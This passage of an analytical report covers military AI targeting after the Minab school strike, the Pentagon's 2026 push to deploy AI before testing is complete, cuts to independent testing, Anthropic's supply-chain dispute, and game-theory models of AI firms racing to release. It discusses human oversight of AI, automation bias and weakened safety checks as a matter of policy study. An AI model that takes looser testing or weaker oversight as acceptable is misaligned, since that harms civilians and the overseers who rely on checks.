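The best-supported explanation is outdated intelligence. Central Command took the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency information, and the target list described the building as a factory, according to newspaper accounts that Newser summarises. An analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, The Decoder reports. But the analyst's tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

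Officials may have missed a later chance to catch the mistake. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software had repeatedly shown users warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Whether AI contributed to the strike is still in dispute. In March, officials told The New York Times that human error was more likely the cause than new technology. Albergotti's sources also blamed people, and argued that AI might have prevented the strike by comparing satellite images or searching the internet. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) recounts a September Bloomberg report that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review blamed old intelligence,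 outdated images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

These accounts can be reconciled, because Maven could have recommended a building that people had wrongly listed as military years earlier. Bad data would then have caused the original mistake, and the software may have made someone more likely to act on it. The public does not know why Maven recommended the site, what the last reviewers saw, or who dismissed the warnings. The Pentagon's report could answer some of these questions. Lawmakers demanded its findings in July, but in October Hegseth's advisers told staff that it would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

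Cuts to the staff who protect civilians could also have mattered. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Pentagon ended a programme that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). The military had also reportedly added hundreds of sites to its lists of possible targets in the weeks before the war, giving reviewers more to check.

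American forces made similar mistakes before they had Maven's current tools. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with a 2015 strike that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians after the military misidentified them. The comparison is a good reason not to treat Minab as a new kind of failure. The risk may still have grown, because forces that attack ten times as many targets at the same error rate will make ten times as many mistakes.

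### What a human approval step can catch

Suppose that 5% of proposed targets are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of these. The table uses invented numbers to show how many wrong targets remain at different speeds.

| Targets proposed per day | Wrong targets | Share that reviewers catch | Wrong targets struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 80% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50% | 25 |

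Increasing the number of targets from 100 a day to 1,000 increases wrong strikes tenfold if reviewers still catch the same share of mistakes, and 25-fold if haste means they catch only half of them. To keep wrong strikes at one a day, reviewers would have to catch 98% of the mistakes while handling ten times as many targets.

There is no public figure for the share of errors that Maven's reviewers catch. Researchers have often found automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. In earlier wars, people had little time to check the machine. Patriot crews in 2003 had about a minute to question a computer that had mistaken a British aircraft for a missile, and Israeli officers described spending 20 seconds on each person that Lavender marked. These cases show that a human check can fail badly, but not how often it does.

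During exercises, the Pentagon could insert known mistakes into a target list, such as a hospital labelled as a barracks, and count how many the reviewers find at 100 targets a day and at 1,000. Without such a test, commanders may know how often the software is wrong but not how often they will strike the wrong place.

Witnesses at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, warned on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI leaves them less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists no serving officer or Pentagon official.

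Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own and that commanders decide whether to strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software since Minab. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also tightened its rules for refreshing old targets and uses more publicly available information.

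These changes address the apparent causes of the strike more directly than a promise that a person will approve each strike. But Maven still can't correct the official intelligence databases, so a wrong entry may remain after Maven flags it. If CNN's sources are right about the earlier warnings, commanders also need a rule that halts a strike until someone has resolved the warning.

Stanley argues that refusing to change also has risks. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that in September he called the military's customary way of working "the most risky course of action". Minab gives this some support, because the older, largely human process put the school on the list and kept it there, and better software might have removed it. This supports using AI to check targets, but gives no reason to strike more of them per day.

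Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that a bill introduced in the House in July would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. This would help if a model had invented a target or misread an image. It might not have saved the school in Minab, because people had created the false entry without AI, so a commander could have used it as the required confirmation. A recent satellite photograph would have been a better check, even if software had examined it. The confirming source needs to be up to date and independent of the original information.

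A Senate bill by Elissa Slotkin would allow AI systems to use force only if their error rates are no higher than those of trained people. Early Maven would have failed this test, with 60% accuracy compared with 84% for people. The rule is sensible for weapons but would be too strict for software that sorts video nobody has time to watch.

Human approval can therefore make a high failure rate acceptable if reviewers have time, current evidence and the authority to stop a strike, and if someone has measured how many mistakes they catch. Adding more reviewers hardly helps when they see only the same outdated entries as the software, because they would miss every mistake those entries cause, even if they caught all the others.

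### What speed gained against Iran

The strikes of the first 24 hours killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the war continued nearly nine months later. Khamenei's son led the country, Iranian forces were still attacking American positions, and few oil tankers risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official who testified at the September hearing, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

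No one can know how the war would have gone at a slower pace. Quick strikes may have destroyed weapons that would otherwise have killed Americans, Israelis or people in neighbouring countries. But the number of targets hit is a poor measure of success, and targeting was only one of the limits on the campaign. An army that already finds targets faster than it can replace its missiles gains little from finding them even faster. Stanley said the war had shown that the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations around the munitions it would have over the next 90 days.

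Speed is most useful against targets that can move or shoot back. A building that has been on a list for years will still be there the next day, and the United States and Israel chose when to start the war. If each of the first day's 1,000 targets had needed an extra hour of checking, 100 analysts could have finished in ten hours. There may have been military reasons to attack on that date, but analysts had had far more than a day to check the older targets.

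Iran, like Hamas, was not about to deploy a comparable targeting system. The argument about rivals mainly concerns China, which Stanley named in testimony as a country to deter. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, argues more broadly that "this is a have, have-not world" in which the West needs capabilities that others lack. A war with China might require commanders to handle thousands of moving targets quickly. That is a reason to develop Maven and practise with it in peacetime, but it does not justify skipping a check on an old target in Iran.

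## The Pentagon's 2026 rule that delay is riskier than imperfect AI

Seven weeks before the war with Iran began, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the whole American military to adopt AI faster. His memorandum of 9 January 2026 told commanders that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a system's behaviour matches what the people responsible for it want. Hegseth did not define the word, so "imperfect alignment" could cover anything from a chatbot that misreads a request to a weapon that attacks the wrong vehicle.

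Hegseth's rule applies to a department with three million staff. By February 2026 the department had reported 378 uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report to Congress published on 14 October 2026. The harm an error can do varies greatly among those uses, so the rule may be right for some of them but badly wrong for others.

### What Hegseth ordered

The Department of War memorandum requires the Pentagon's AI office to work with AI companies to get their latest models to troops within 30 days of public release. Seven leading projects set the pace, including one that gives staff commercial models at every classification level and another that develops AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Each project had six months to produce a first demonstration.

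Project leaders report every month on how quickly they deploy new software. The AI office ranks a larger group of projects by speed and impact. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in a statute. Officials who refuse the AI office's requests for data must justify the refusal within seven days, and military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

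Hegseth seems to have seen testing rules as obstacles. His list of "blockers" includes "test and evaluation and certification" and ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". The wording is ambiguous, though, because he told the department to eliminate blockers "to" the items on the list, which could also mean removing obstacles to testing.

The incentives also favor speed. A manager who spends an extra month on testing will look slow in the next report. Hegseth made quick delivery of new models "a primary procurement criterion". He gave the same status to "model objectivity", by which he meant freedom from ideological tuning, but not to reliability.

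He did ask for measures of how much people use each system and how it affects their missions, and for feedback from operators within days. Those measures should expose software that troops find useless, but they are less likely to catch errors that users don't notice, because an analyst who believes a false summary still counts as a user.

### Six quantities behind the claim

Suppose the department can either use a system while testing continues or hold it back until the tests are finished. Using it early is the better choice if

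q × L + N × (1 − f) × G > N × f × H

Here q is the probability that waiting lets a rival get ahead, and L is the loss if it does. N is the number of times the department would use the system during the wait, and f is its failure rate. G is the average gain from a success, and H is the average harm from a failure. The left side is what the department loses by waiting, and the right side is the harm from failures.

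Hegseth's memorandum gives no figure for any of the six quantities and names no rival state. Intelligence agencies may have secret estimates of q and L. The monthly reports he ordered will help the department estimate N and perhaps G, but none of the required measures covers f or H. After a year of these reports, the department could know exactly how fast it was moving but not whether delay is riskier than imperfect AI.

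Two invented examples show how much the case for early deployment depends on the use. In the first, staff use a model to draft 1,000 documents, and 10% of the drafts are bad. Each good draft saves an hour, and each bad one wastes two. Early use saves 900 hours and wastes 200, so it is worthwhile even without a rival.

In the second case, officers use a model 1,000 times to help choose targets, and it fails 2% of the time. But a failure does 100 times as much harm as a success does good. If a success counts as 1, the gain is 980 and the harm is 2,000, so early use makes sense only if q × L exceeds 1,020. If waiting has a 5% chance of letting a rival get ahead, the resulting loss would have to outweigh the good done by 20,400 successes. Justifying early use therefore takes a much stronger argument from rivalry than in the first case, even though this model fails less often.

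Hegseth also told the department to weigh risks "as if we were at war". As with Replicator, much of the loss from delay happens only if a war begins before the department has caught up. If the chance of that is 5%, treating war as certain multiplies this part of the expected loss by 20. The case for preparing in peacetime doesn't justify that assumption, because it already rests on the real probability of war.

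In a speech at SpaceX that month, Hegseth weighed the risks "to U.S. national security" of moving slowly against the "impacts" of imperfect alignment, as quoted in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). He did not say whose losses count as impacts. If H leaves out foreign civilians, many more targeting systems will appear worth using early.

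### Thirty days to test a new model

The best argument for the 30-day target is that staff waiting for a new model usually keep using an old one. If the old model gives a wrong answer 6% of the time and the new one 4%, a month's delay in which staff ask 10,000 questions causes 200 extra errors. Hegseth relied on this kind of improvement when he wrote that models were becoming "smarter and more robust every day".

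A lower failure rate doesn't guarantee less harm. Suppose the old model makes 600 ordinary errors and the new one makes only 400, but four of those 400 are unfamiliar errors that users fail to catch, each doing as much damage as 100 ordinary ones. The new model then does as much harm as 796 ordinary errors, compared with 600 for the old model. People who have worked with a model for months also learn where it tends to go wrong, and some of that knowledge no longer applies when a new model replaces it.

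Whether 30 days is long enough to find such errors depends on how many trials the testers can run. The table shows how many trials in a row a system must pass before testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below a given level.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Trials per day over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 1,000 |

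Testers can run thousands of questions through a language model overnight if they already have the questions and correct answers. A month may be plenty of time to test a model for office work. Trials that need aircraft, a firing range or experienced officers take much longer, and some conditions do not occur every month. Early Maven's accuracy at recognising tanks halved in snow, and testers working only in July would have missed this unless they had winter footage.

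The department could reduce the problem by keeping a permanent set of difficult tests for each task and running it on every new model. It could also use longer trials for weapons than for office software. Hegseth's 30-day target does not distinguish between the two kinds of system.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers intelligence agencies as well as the military and replaces President Biden's policy on their use of AI. Its four parts are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The adoption part requires agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". The assurance part requires them to ensure that the AI they use is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

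NSPM-11 defines these four words. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. A robust one maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some its designers did not intend. People can shape a steerable system's internal behaviour towards their objectives, and they can monitor and correct a controllable one.

The first two definitions correspond to failure rates in expected and unexpected conditions, respectively, but neither includes a number. Taken literally, "without failure" would rule out practically every AI system, so officials will have to decide how much failure to accept, and NSPM-11 sets no safety threshold.

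Analysts disagree about whether the memorandum keeps or removes earlier safeguards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* calls the standard precise and reads it as requiring testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. Biden's policy sent the most advanced models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, while the new one makes assurance part of the contract and moves testing into the national security agencies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) likewise presents the policy as a way to adopt AI faster while ensuring its responsible use.

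*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's references to constitutional rights as lip service. Small Wars Journal (2026) supports both sides, noting that the administration kept Biden's language on human accountability and civil liberties but dropped the requirement for several layers of review before deployment.

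Both readings have a basis in the text, because Trump kept demands about results but removed procedures for checking them. Dropping a layer of review is not necessarily dangerous, since government testers can use secret data and realistic military tasks that an outside body might never see, and one good test may reveal more problems than reviews by three committees. The weakness is that agencies under orders to hurry will now judge their own systems.

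Much therefore depends on rules that NSPM-11 leaves officials to write. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI, and called for an AI test range if money is available. Neither Trump's memorandum nor Hegseth's specifies what should happen if the 30 days run out before the tests are finished. The promise of reliability means little if the model goes into use anyway, but if deployment waits for the tests, the deadline is only a target and the policy is much closer to ordinary caution than Hegseth's language suggests.

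### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disagreed with the Pentagon about who may decide that a model is too unreliable for a particular use. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

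The government refused any such restrictions. Hegseth's January memorandum had already called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and for contracts allowing "any lawful use". Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want AI weapons that operated without human involvement. If so, Anthropic was asking the department to give up something it did not plan to do, and the dispute was more about a supplier's right to set limits than about Claude's reliability.

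The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts a company's defence business. Doubts about Claude's usefulness probably don't explain the designation, because the military used Claude in the war with Iran.

The Pentagon reasonably argues that a company able to switch off a system during a battle adds another way for the system to fail, and that voters can't remove the company's executives. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects troops from suddenly losing a system, but a company that discovers a dangerous fault might have to wait for permission to fix it.

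Anthropic argues that the builder of a model knows things about its weaknesses that a buyer does not. GAO's survey of military AI projects gives this some support. An Air Force respondent complained that companies' own models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Such a buyer will find it hard to estimate f for itself. But a supplier may know little about secret missions, and so about H or L. A company also has its reputation to protect, which may make it more cautious than the public interest requires. Amodei's statement gave no failure rate, so outsiders can't use it to calculate how far current models fall short.

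Courts have reached different results under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a second designation by two votes to one (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

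These rulings concern the government's power over a supplier, not whether a model like Claude is good enough to choose targets by itself. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly notes that NSPM-11 limits AI to lawful uses but leaves open whether the companies, the president, the courts or Congress should decide where the limits are.

### Autonomous weapons and a new command

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban them or require a person to approve every attack, but senior officials must review most fully autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment.

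NSPM-11 required Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. Before that deadline, Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing definitions and warned that people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition determines which systems face the extra reviews. A drone that finds and attacks a vehicle by itself clearly qualifies, but it is harder to classify software that recommends 1,000 targets a day to officers who approve nearly all of them.

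The directive is also department policy, so a secretary can rewrite it. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements but not an Act of Congress. If Congress passed the House bill on checking AI-generated targets and Senator Slotkin's bill on error rates, they would therefore bind the Pentagon more firmly than the directive does. Unlike NSPM-11, Slotkin's bill also sets a threshold that testers could measure, the error rate of trained people.

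The Pentagon is building an organisation to field such weapons in much larger numbers. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to reach an initial level of readiness by 1 October 2027.

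A new command of this kind needs approval from Congress, and the planners intended to discuss its powers with lawmakers by the end of 2026. According to their memorandum, Hegseth can delegate his existing authority if Congress doesn't pass legislation. The command's stated mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons. Putting one officer in charge could improve safety if that officer also collected failure reports from every service, because the Army and Navy might otherwise discover the same fault separately.

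### Fewer people to find the failures

In May 2025, more than seven months before his AI memorandum, Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified the cut by citing redundant work that slowed weapons deployment. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, about the cost of one missile defence intercept test.

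The size of the cut depends on the starting point. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported a planned reduction from 94 people, 82 of them civilians, to 46, a cut of about half. GAO counted authorised civilian posts, including vacant ones, which fell by 76%, from 126 to 30. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) says the office lost about 74% of its staff and almost 80% of its budget.

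The office had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025, but by then it was overseeing fewer weapons. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which summarises GAO's findings, reports that the office's list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing, so not all of the fall represents lost oversight.

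Even with the shorter list, the work per person grew. The office had about two programmes per authorised civilian post before the cuts and almost four afterwards, with 173 programmes for 45 positions. It had also lost its contractors. Staff told GAO that they now covered weapons outside their expertise and that the office was short of specialists in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that has defeated many drones in Ukraine. Hegseth's reorganisation also closed directorates for emerging technologies and for missile defence, though the office built up new units for cyber and space.

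Coverage is thinnest for the Pentagon's fastest projects. The office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects in the middle tier of acquisition, a quicker route for buying weapons. Staff feared that the armed services would use this route to avoid the testing that the law requires for other programmes.

Congress asked GAO to examine the reorganisation. GAO's report, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", as Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported. GAO did not identify a weapon that had already done so, which is only partly reassuring because an office with fewer testers is less likely to find one.

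In November 2025 Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This can be a good trade if the acquisition risk is wasting money on a drone that never works and the operational risk is sending troops to war without drones. But a fault that testers miss becomes an operational risk when soldiers depend on the weapon.

### Plans for responsible AI that remain unfinished

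GAO's October report examined a separate set of safeguards, the department's Responsible AI programme. The programme grew out of ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020. A 2021 memorandum added six guidelines on matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. According to the plan, the programme would speed up adoption because troops are more willing to use a system they trust.

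By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks, or 45%, were incomplete. The division in charge had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February and was unlikely to hire more. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter setting out roles or how often to meet. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with.

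Hegseth's January memorandum can't have caused most of this. The plan was more than three years old when the memorandum came out, and the council had stopped meeting before he took office. Neglect under two administrations is a better explanation, though an order to move faster gives overstretched officials little reason to finish the work.

GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, one in each of ten military services and agencies. Six had identified risks in using their system in real operations. Four said their project's requirements did not follow the Responsible AI guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

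The last answer is the most worrying, because people learn little from early use if nobody records what goes wrong. The six teams that found risks may simply have looked harder than the others, which a good testing policy should encourage.

Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department, and GAO did not try to do so. Even if they had been a random sample, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 12% to about 74%. Most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow the guidelines, which are not binding, and some projects were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, described the guidelines to NPR as a memo that the department had "signaled that should be implemented".

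The Pentagon agreed to write a charter for the council and deal with the shortage of staff, but had done neither by 22 October. The Marine Corps also said in a response that its Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where many of the most dangerous uses are likely to be.

### How close China is

Hegseth described military AI as a race but also wrote that the United States was ahead. In the race models, a state with a comfortable lead has less reason to take risks than one with a rival close behind. His memorandum does not give the length of the lead or distinguish a lead in AI models from a lead in weapons and procedures that troops can use, which takes much longer to build.

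GAO notes that U.S. adversaries are investing heavily in AI, and according to NSPM-11, competitors are using military AI with little regard for human oversight. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Chinese procurement records, patents and research papers described military uses for models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Researchers at one Chinese university said their system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Like the Pentagon's figures for Maven's speed, this claim doesn't show how often the assessments are right.

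Chinese officers and defence researchers have strongly doubted the reliability of military AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, reviews dozens of their journal articles. Many of the writers questioned whether commanders could trust AI in combat. They also complained of poor military data, weak sensors and networks, and difficulty testing AI systems.

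The complaint about data fits other evidence. China has not fought a major war since 1979, while Hegseth listed two decades of combat data among the American advantages that "no other military can replicate". The doubts also weaken the suggestion that America's competitors don't care about human control, because officers who distrust a system have their own reason to keep a person in charge of it.

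But journal articles are an imperfect guide to what an army will do. Chinese officers who want a larger budget have a reason to emphasize their country's weaknesses, just as American officers have a reason to emphasize Chinese strengths. The articles also predate current AI models. China may have solved some of these problems since then, or may deploy systems that its own experts distrust.

Copying could also shorten the American lead. NSPM-11 calls for protection against "malicious distillation", in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to reproduce its abilities. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that China is the main concern. If China can copy a model soon after its release, the model gives the United States only a brief advantage, and a more lasting one would have to come from using it better. The risk of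 copying therefore supports spending on security as strongly as it supports Hegseth's emphasis on quick adoption.

A month of extra testing for every release would leave American forces a month behind the newest public model, including on the day a war began. The harm depends on how much a model improves in a month and how much of that improvement matters in battle. It is probably small for a force that already has working weapons, good data and trained officers, but it would be much greater if approvals took a year or more, as Hegseth complained they often did. His evidence better supports shortening the committee work that delays testing than shortening the tests.

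The memorandum may also affect the rival's behaviour. Chinese officers can read that the American military has decided to accept imperfect alignment. Officers who want to wait for more reliable systems now have a harder time persuading their superiors, and colleagues who want to hurry can quote Hegseth in support.

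## AI companies deciding whether to release before a rival

AI companies also have to choose between releasing a system that might fail and letting a competitor release first, but unlike an army, they can often withdraw a system that goes wrong. Because they build their leading models in similar ways, one company can learn about the risks of its own model by watching what happens when a rival releases one.

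*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) includes both features in a model with two firms and two periods. Each firm has a technology that is unsafe with probability λ. The firm can release the technology in the first period, or test it first and decide in the second whether to release it. A safe technology always passes the test, but an unsafe one fails only with probability β.

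A firm with a safe technology earns 1 in each period that the firm has the market to itself. An unsafe technology causes a catastrophe when it is released. The firm then owes L in liability, and the harm to society is at least as large. The catastrophe reveals to everyone that the technology was unsafe, and the firm withdraws it. Two firms split the market equally, unless one arrived a period earlier, in which case it keeps a larger share, k. The correlation ρ measures how similar the technologies' risks are. At 0 the risks are unrelated, and at 1 the technologies are either both safe or both unsafe.

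### Racing when both firms would rather wait

A release in the first period has an expected loss of A = λL − (1 − λ). If A is negative, both firms release at once and have no reason to regret it. If A is positive and the test catches every unsafe technology, the firms' combined earnings would be highest if both waited, because testing reveals as much as a release would, without the risk.

Going first still has a benefit. If the two periods count equally, its expected value is

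P = (probability that both technologies are safe) × (k − ½)

If P is larger than A, each firm does better by releasing early whatever its rival does, a result Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom. If P is smaller than half of A, both firms wait. If P is between half of A and A, both waiting and both releasing early are stable outcomes. The lower threshold is half of A because two firms that both release in the first period share the market and therefore the expected loss, so a firm that releases early expects to lose less if its rival does the same.

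In an invented example, each technology has a 20% chance of being unsafe and a catastrophe costs the firm 4.5, so A is 0.1.

| Share kept by the first firm | Unrelated risks | Identical risks |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | Both wait | Both wait |
| 60% | Both wait or both release | Both wait or both release |
| 65% | Both wait or both release | Both release |

With a 60% share and unrelated risks, each firm earns 0.48 if both wait and 0.43 if both release. But a firm that waits while its rival releases earns about 0.42, so each will release if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues attribute the outcome in which both release to "fear of missing out". In the two-player table, this situation is a stag hunt, while the race in which each firm releases whatever it expects its rival to do is a prisoner's dilemma.

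The bottom row shows why similar technologies make a race more likely. A head start is valuable only if the rival's technology is also safe, because otherwise the rival never enters the market. Both technologies are safe 64% of the time if their risks are unrelated and 80% of the time if their risks are identical, so the head start is worth a quarter more when the risks are identical.

### Waiting for a rival to take the risk

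Having similar technologies can also make firms wait. If the technologies share all their risks, each firm can learn whether its own is safe by watching the other's release. Waiting is especially attractive to a firm whose own tests are poor.

Suppose the risks are identical, the chance that the technologies are unsafe is 24%, and each firm's test catches only 80% of unsafe technologies. With the same liability and a 60% share for the first firm, the payoffs to the firm choosing the row are:

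| | Rival releases early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Release early** | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| **Wait** | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, but both would earn more if both released than if both waited, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma in reverse. If the chance that the technology is unsafe is slightly lower, at 22%, one firm releases and the other waits. This resembles the game of chicken, except that each firm would prefer the other to release first.

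Firms can also hold back when their risks are unrelated. If releasing first brings little advantage, a firm may wait in the hope that its rival's technology fails, leaving the whole market to the firm that waited.

Choi and colleagues find that as a technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the main problem shifts from firms racing to release it to firms waiting too long. At still higher risks, neither problem arises, because early release would be a mistake and no firm attempts it. More accurate testing can ease or worsen either problem, because it reduces both the firms' incentive to release early and the benefit they would get from it.

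The delay is "too long" for the firms' combined profit, but it may benefit other people. In the example with a 24% risk, early release benefits society only if the harm from a catastrophe would be less than about five times the value of a safe technology to everyone in one period. If the possible harm is very large and the two periods count about equally, society is best off when neither firm releases early.

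The model also assumes that one period of use reveals whether a technology is safe. In practice, someone might use an AI system to plan an attack that happens a year later. A company that watched its rival's release for a month without seeing a disaster would learn little about that danger.

### What liability and regulation could change

A firm's interests differ from the public's partly because customers receive some of the benefits and outsiders suffer some of the harm. Choi and colleagues show that these two differences cancel out when

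L = D / (1 + C)

where D is the total harm from a catastrophe and C is what consumers gain for each 1 of profit. If consumers gain 2, the firm keeps a third of the total benefit and should pay for a third of the harm. A catastrophe that costs society 90 should therefore cost the firm 30. This can't work for a catastrophe whose required liability exceeds what the company could pay.

Liability set in this way makes the firms' combined interests match the public's, but each firm may still want to get ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues therefore recommend reducing the advantage of going first and making technologies less alike. They suggest supporting AI models with weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that anyone can download, and giving academic researchers more computing power and data so they can try different approaches.

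The first suggestion has a drawback because a company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and the model's case for early release depends partly on being able to withdraw an unsafe technology. Where fear of missing out drives the race, Choi and colleagues think governments may have to regulate releases directly, as the EU's AI Act does. They add that international competition makes such rules hard to introduce.

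### How early the first release comes

A company chooses a particular day for a release, which a model with only two periods can't capture. In Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary paper, a model's quality improves and its potential for harm falls as development continues. The first of two firms to release gets a share α of the market. A firm is willing to go first as soon as this is worth as much as following later with a better model:

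α × V(t) = (1 − α) × V(T)

Under the paper's example formulas and an invented rate of progress, a firm without a rival would release after 12 months. With a rival, the first release comes after about 5.5 months if the leader gets 55% of the market, 3.8 months if it gets 60%, and 2.1 months if it gets 70%. Someone who also counted the harm to the public would wait longer than 12 months, so all three releases are too early, and a larger first-mover advantage makes the release even earlier.

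The paper states that both firms release at this moment, which is inconsistent with its equations, which describe a leader and a later follower.

Qi also finds that a compulsory waiting period can backfire if a firm has to stop improving its model when the wait begins. With a one-month wait and a 60% share, the firm would submit its model after 2.8 months instead of 3.8. The public would get the model on the same day as it would without the wait, but in a worse state. A minimum quality standard avoids this problem, and so might a waiting period in which the firm can keep fixing the model. Voluntary promises to wait can also work if rivals can see them and detect when a firm breaks them.

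### OpenAI's clause about a less careful rival

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets safety thresholds for the company's most capable models. For example, if a model can give novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing the model. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

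The framework makes an exception for a rival that develops or releases such a model without comparable safeguards. In that case, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
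- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support this claim.

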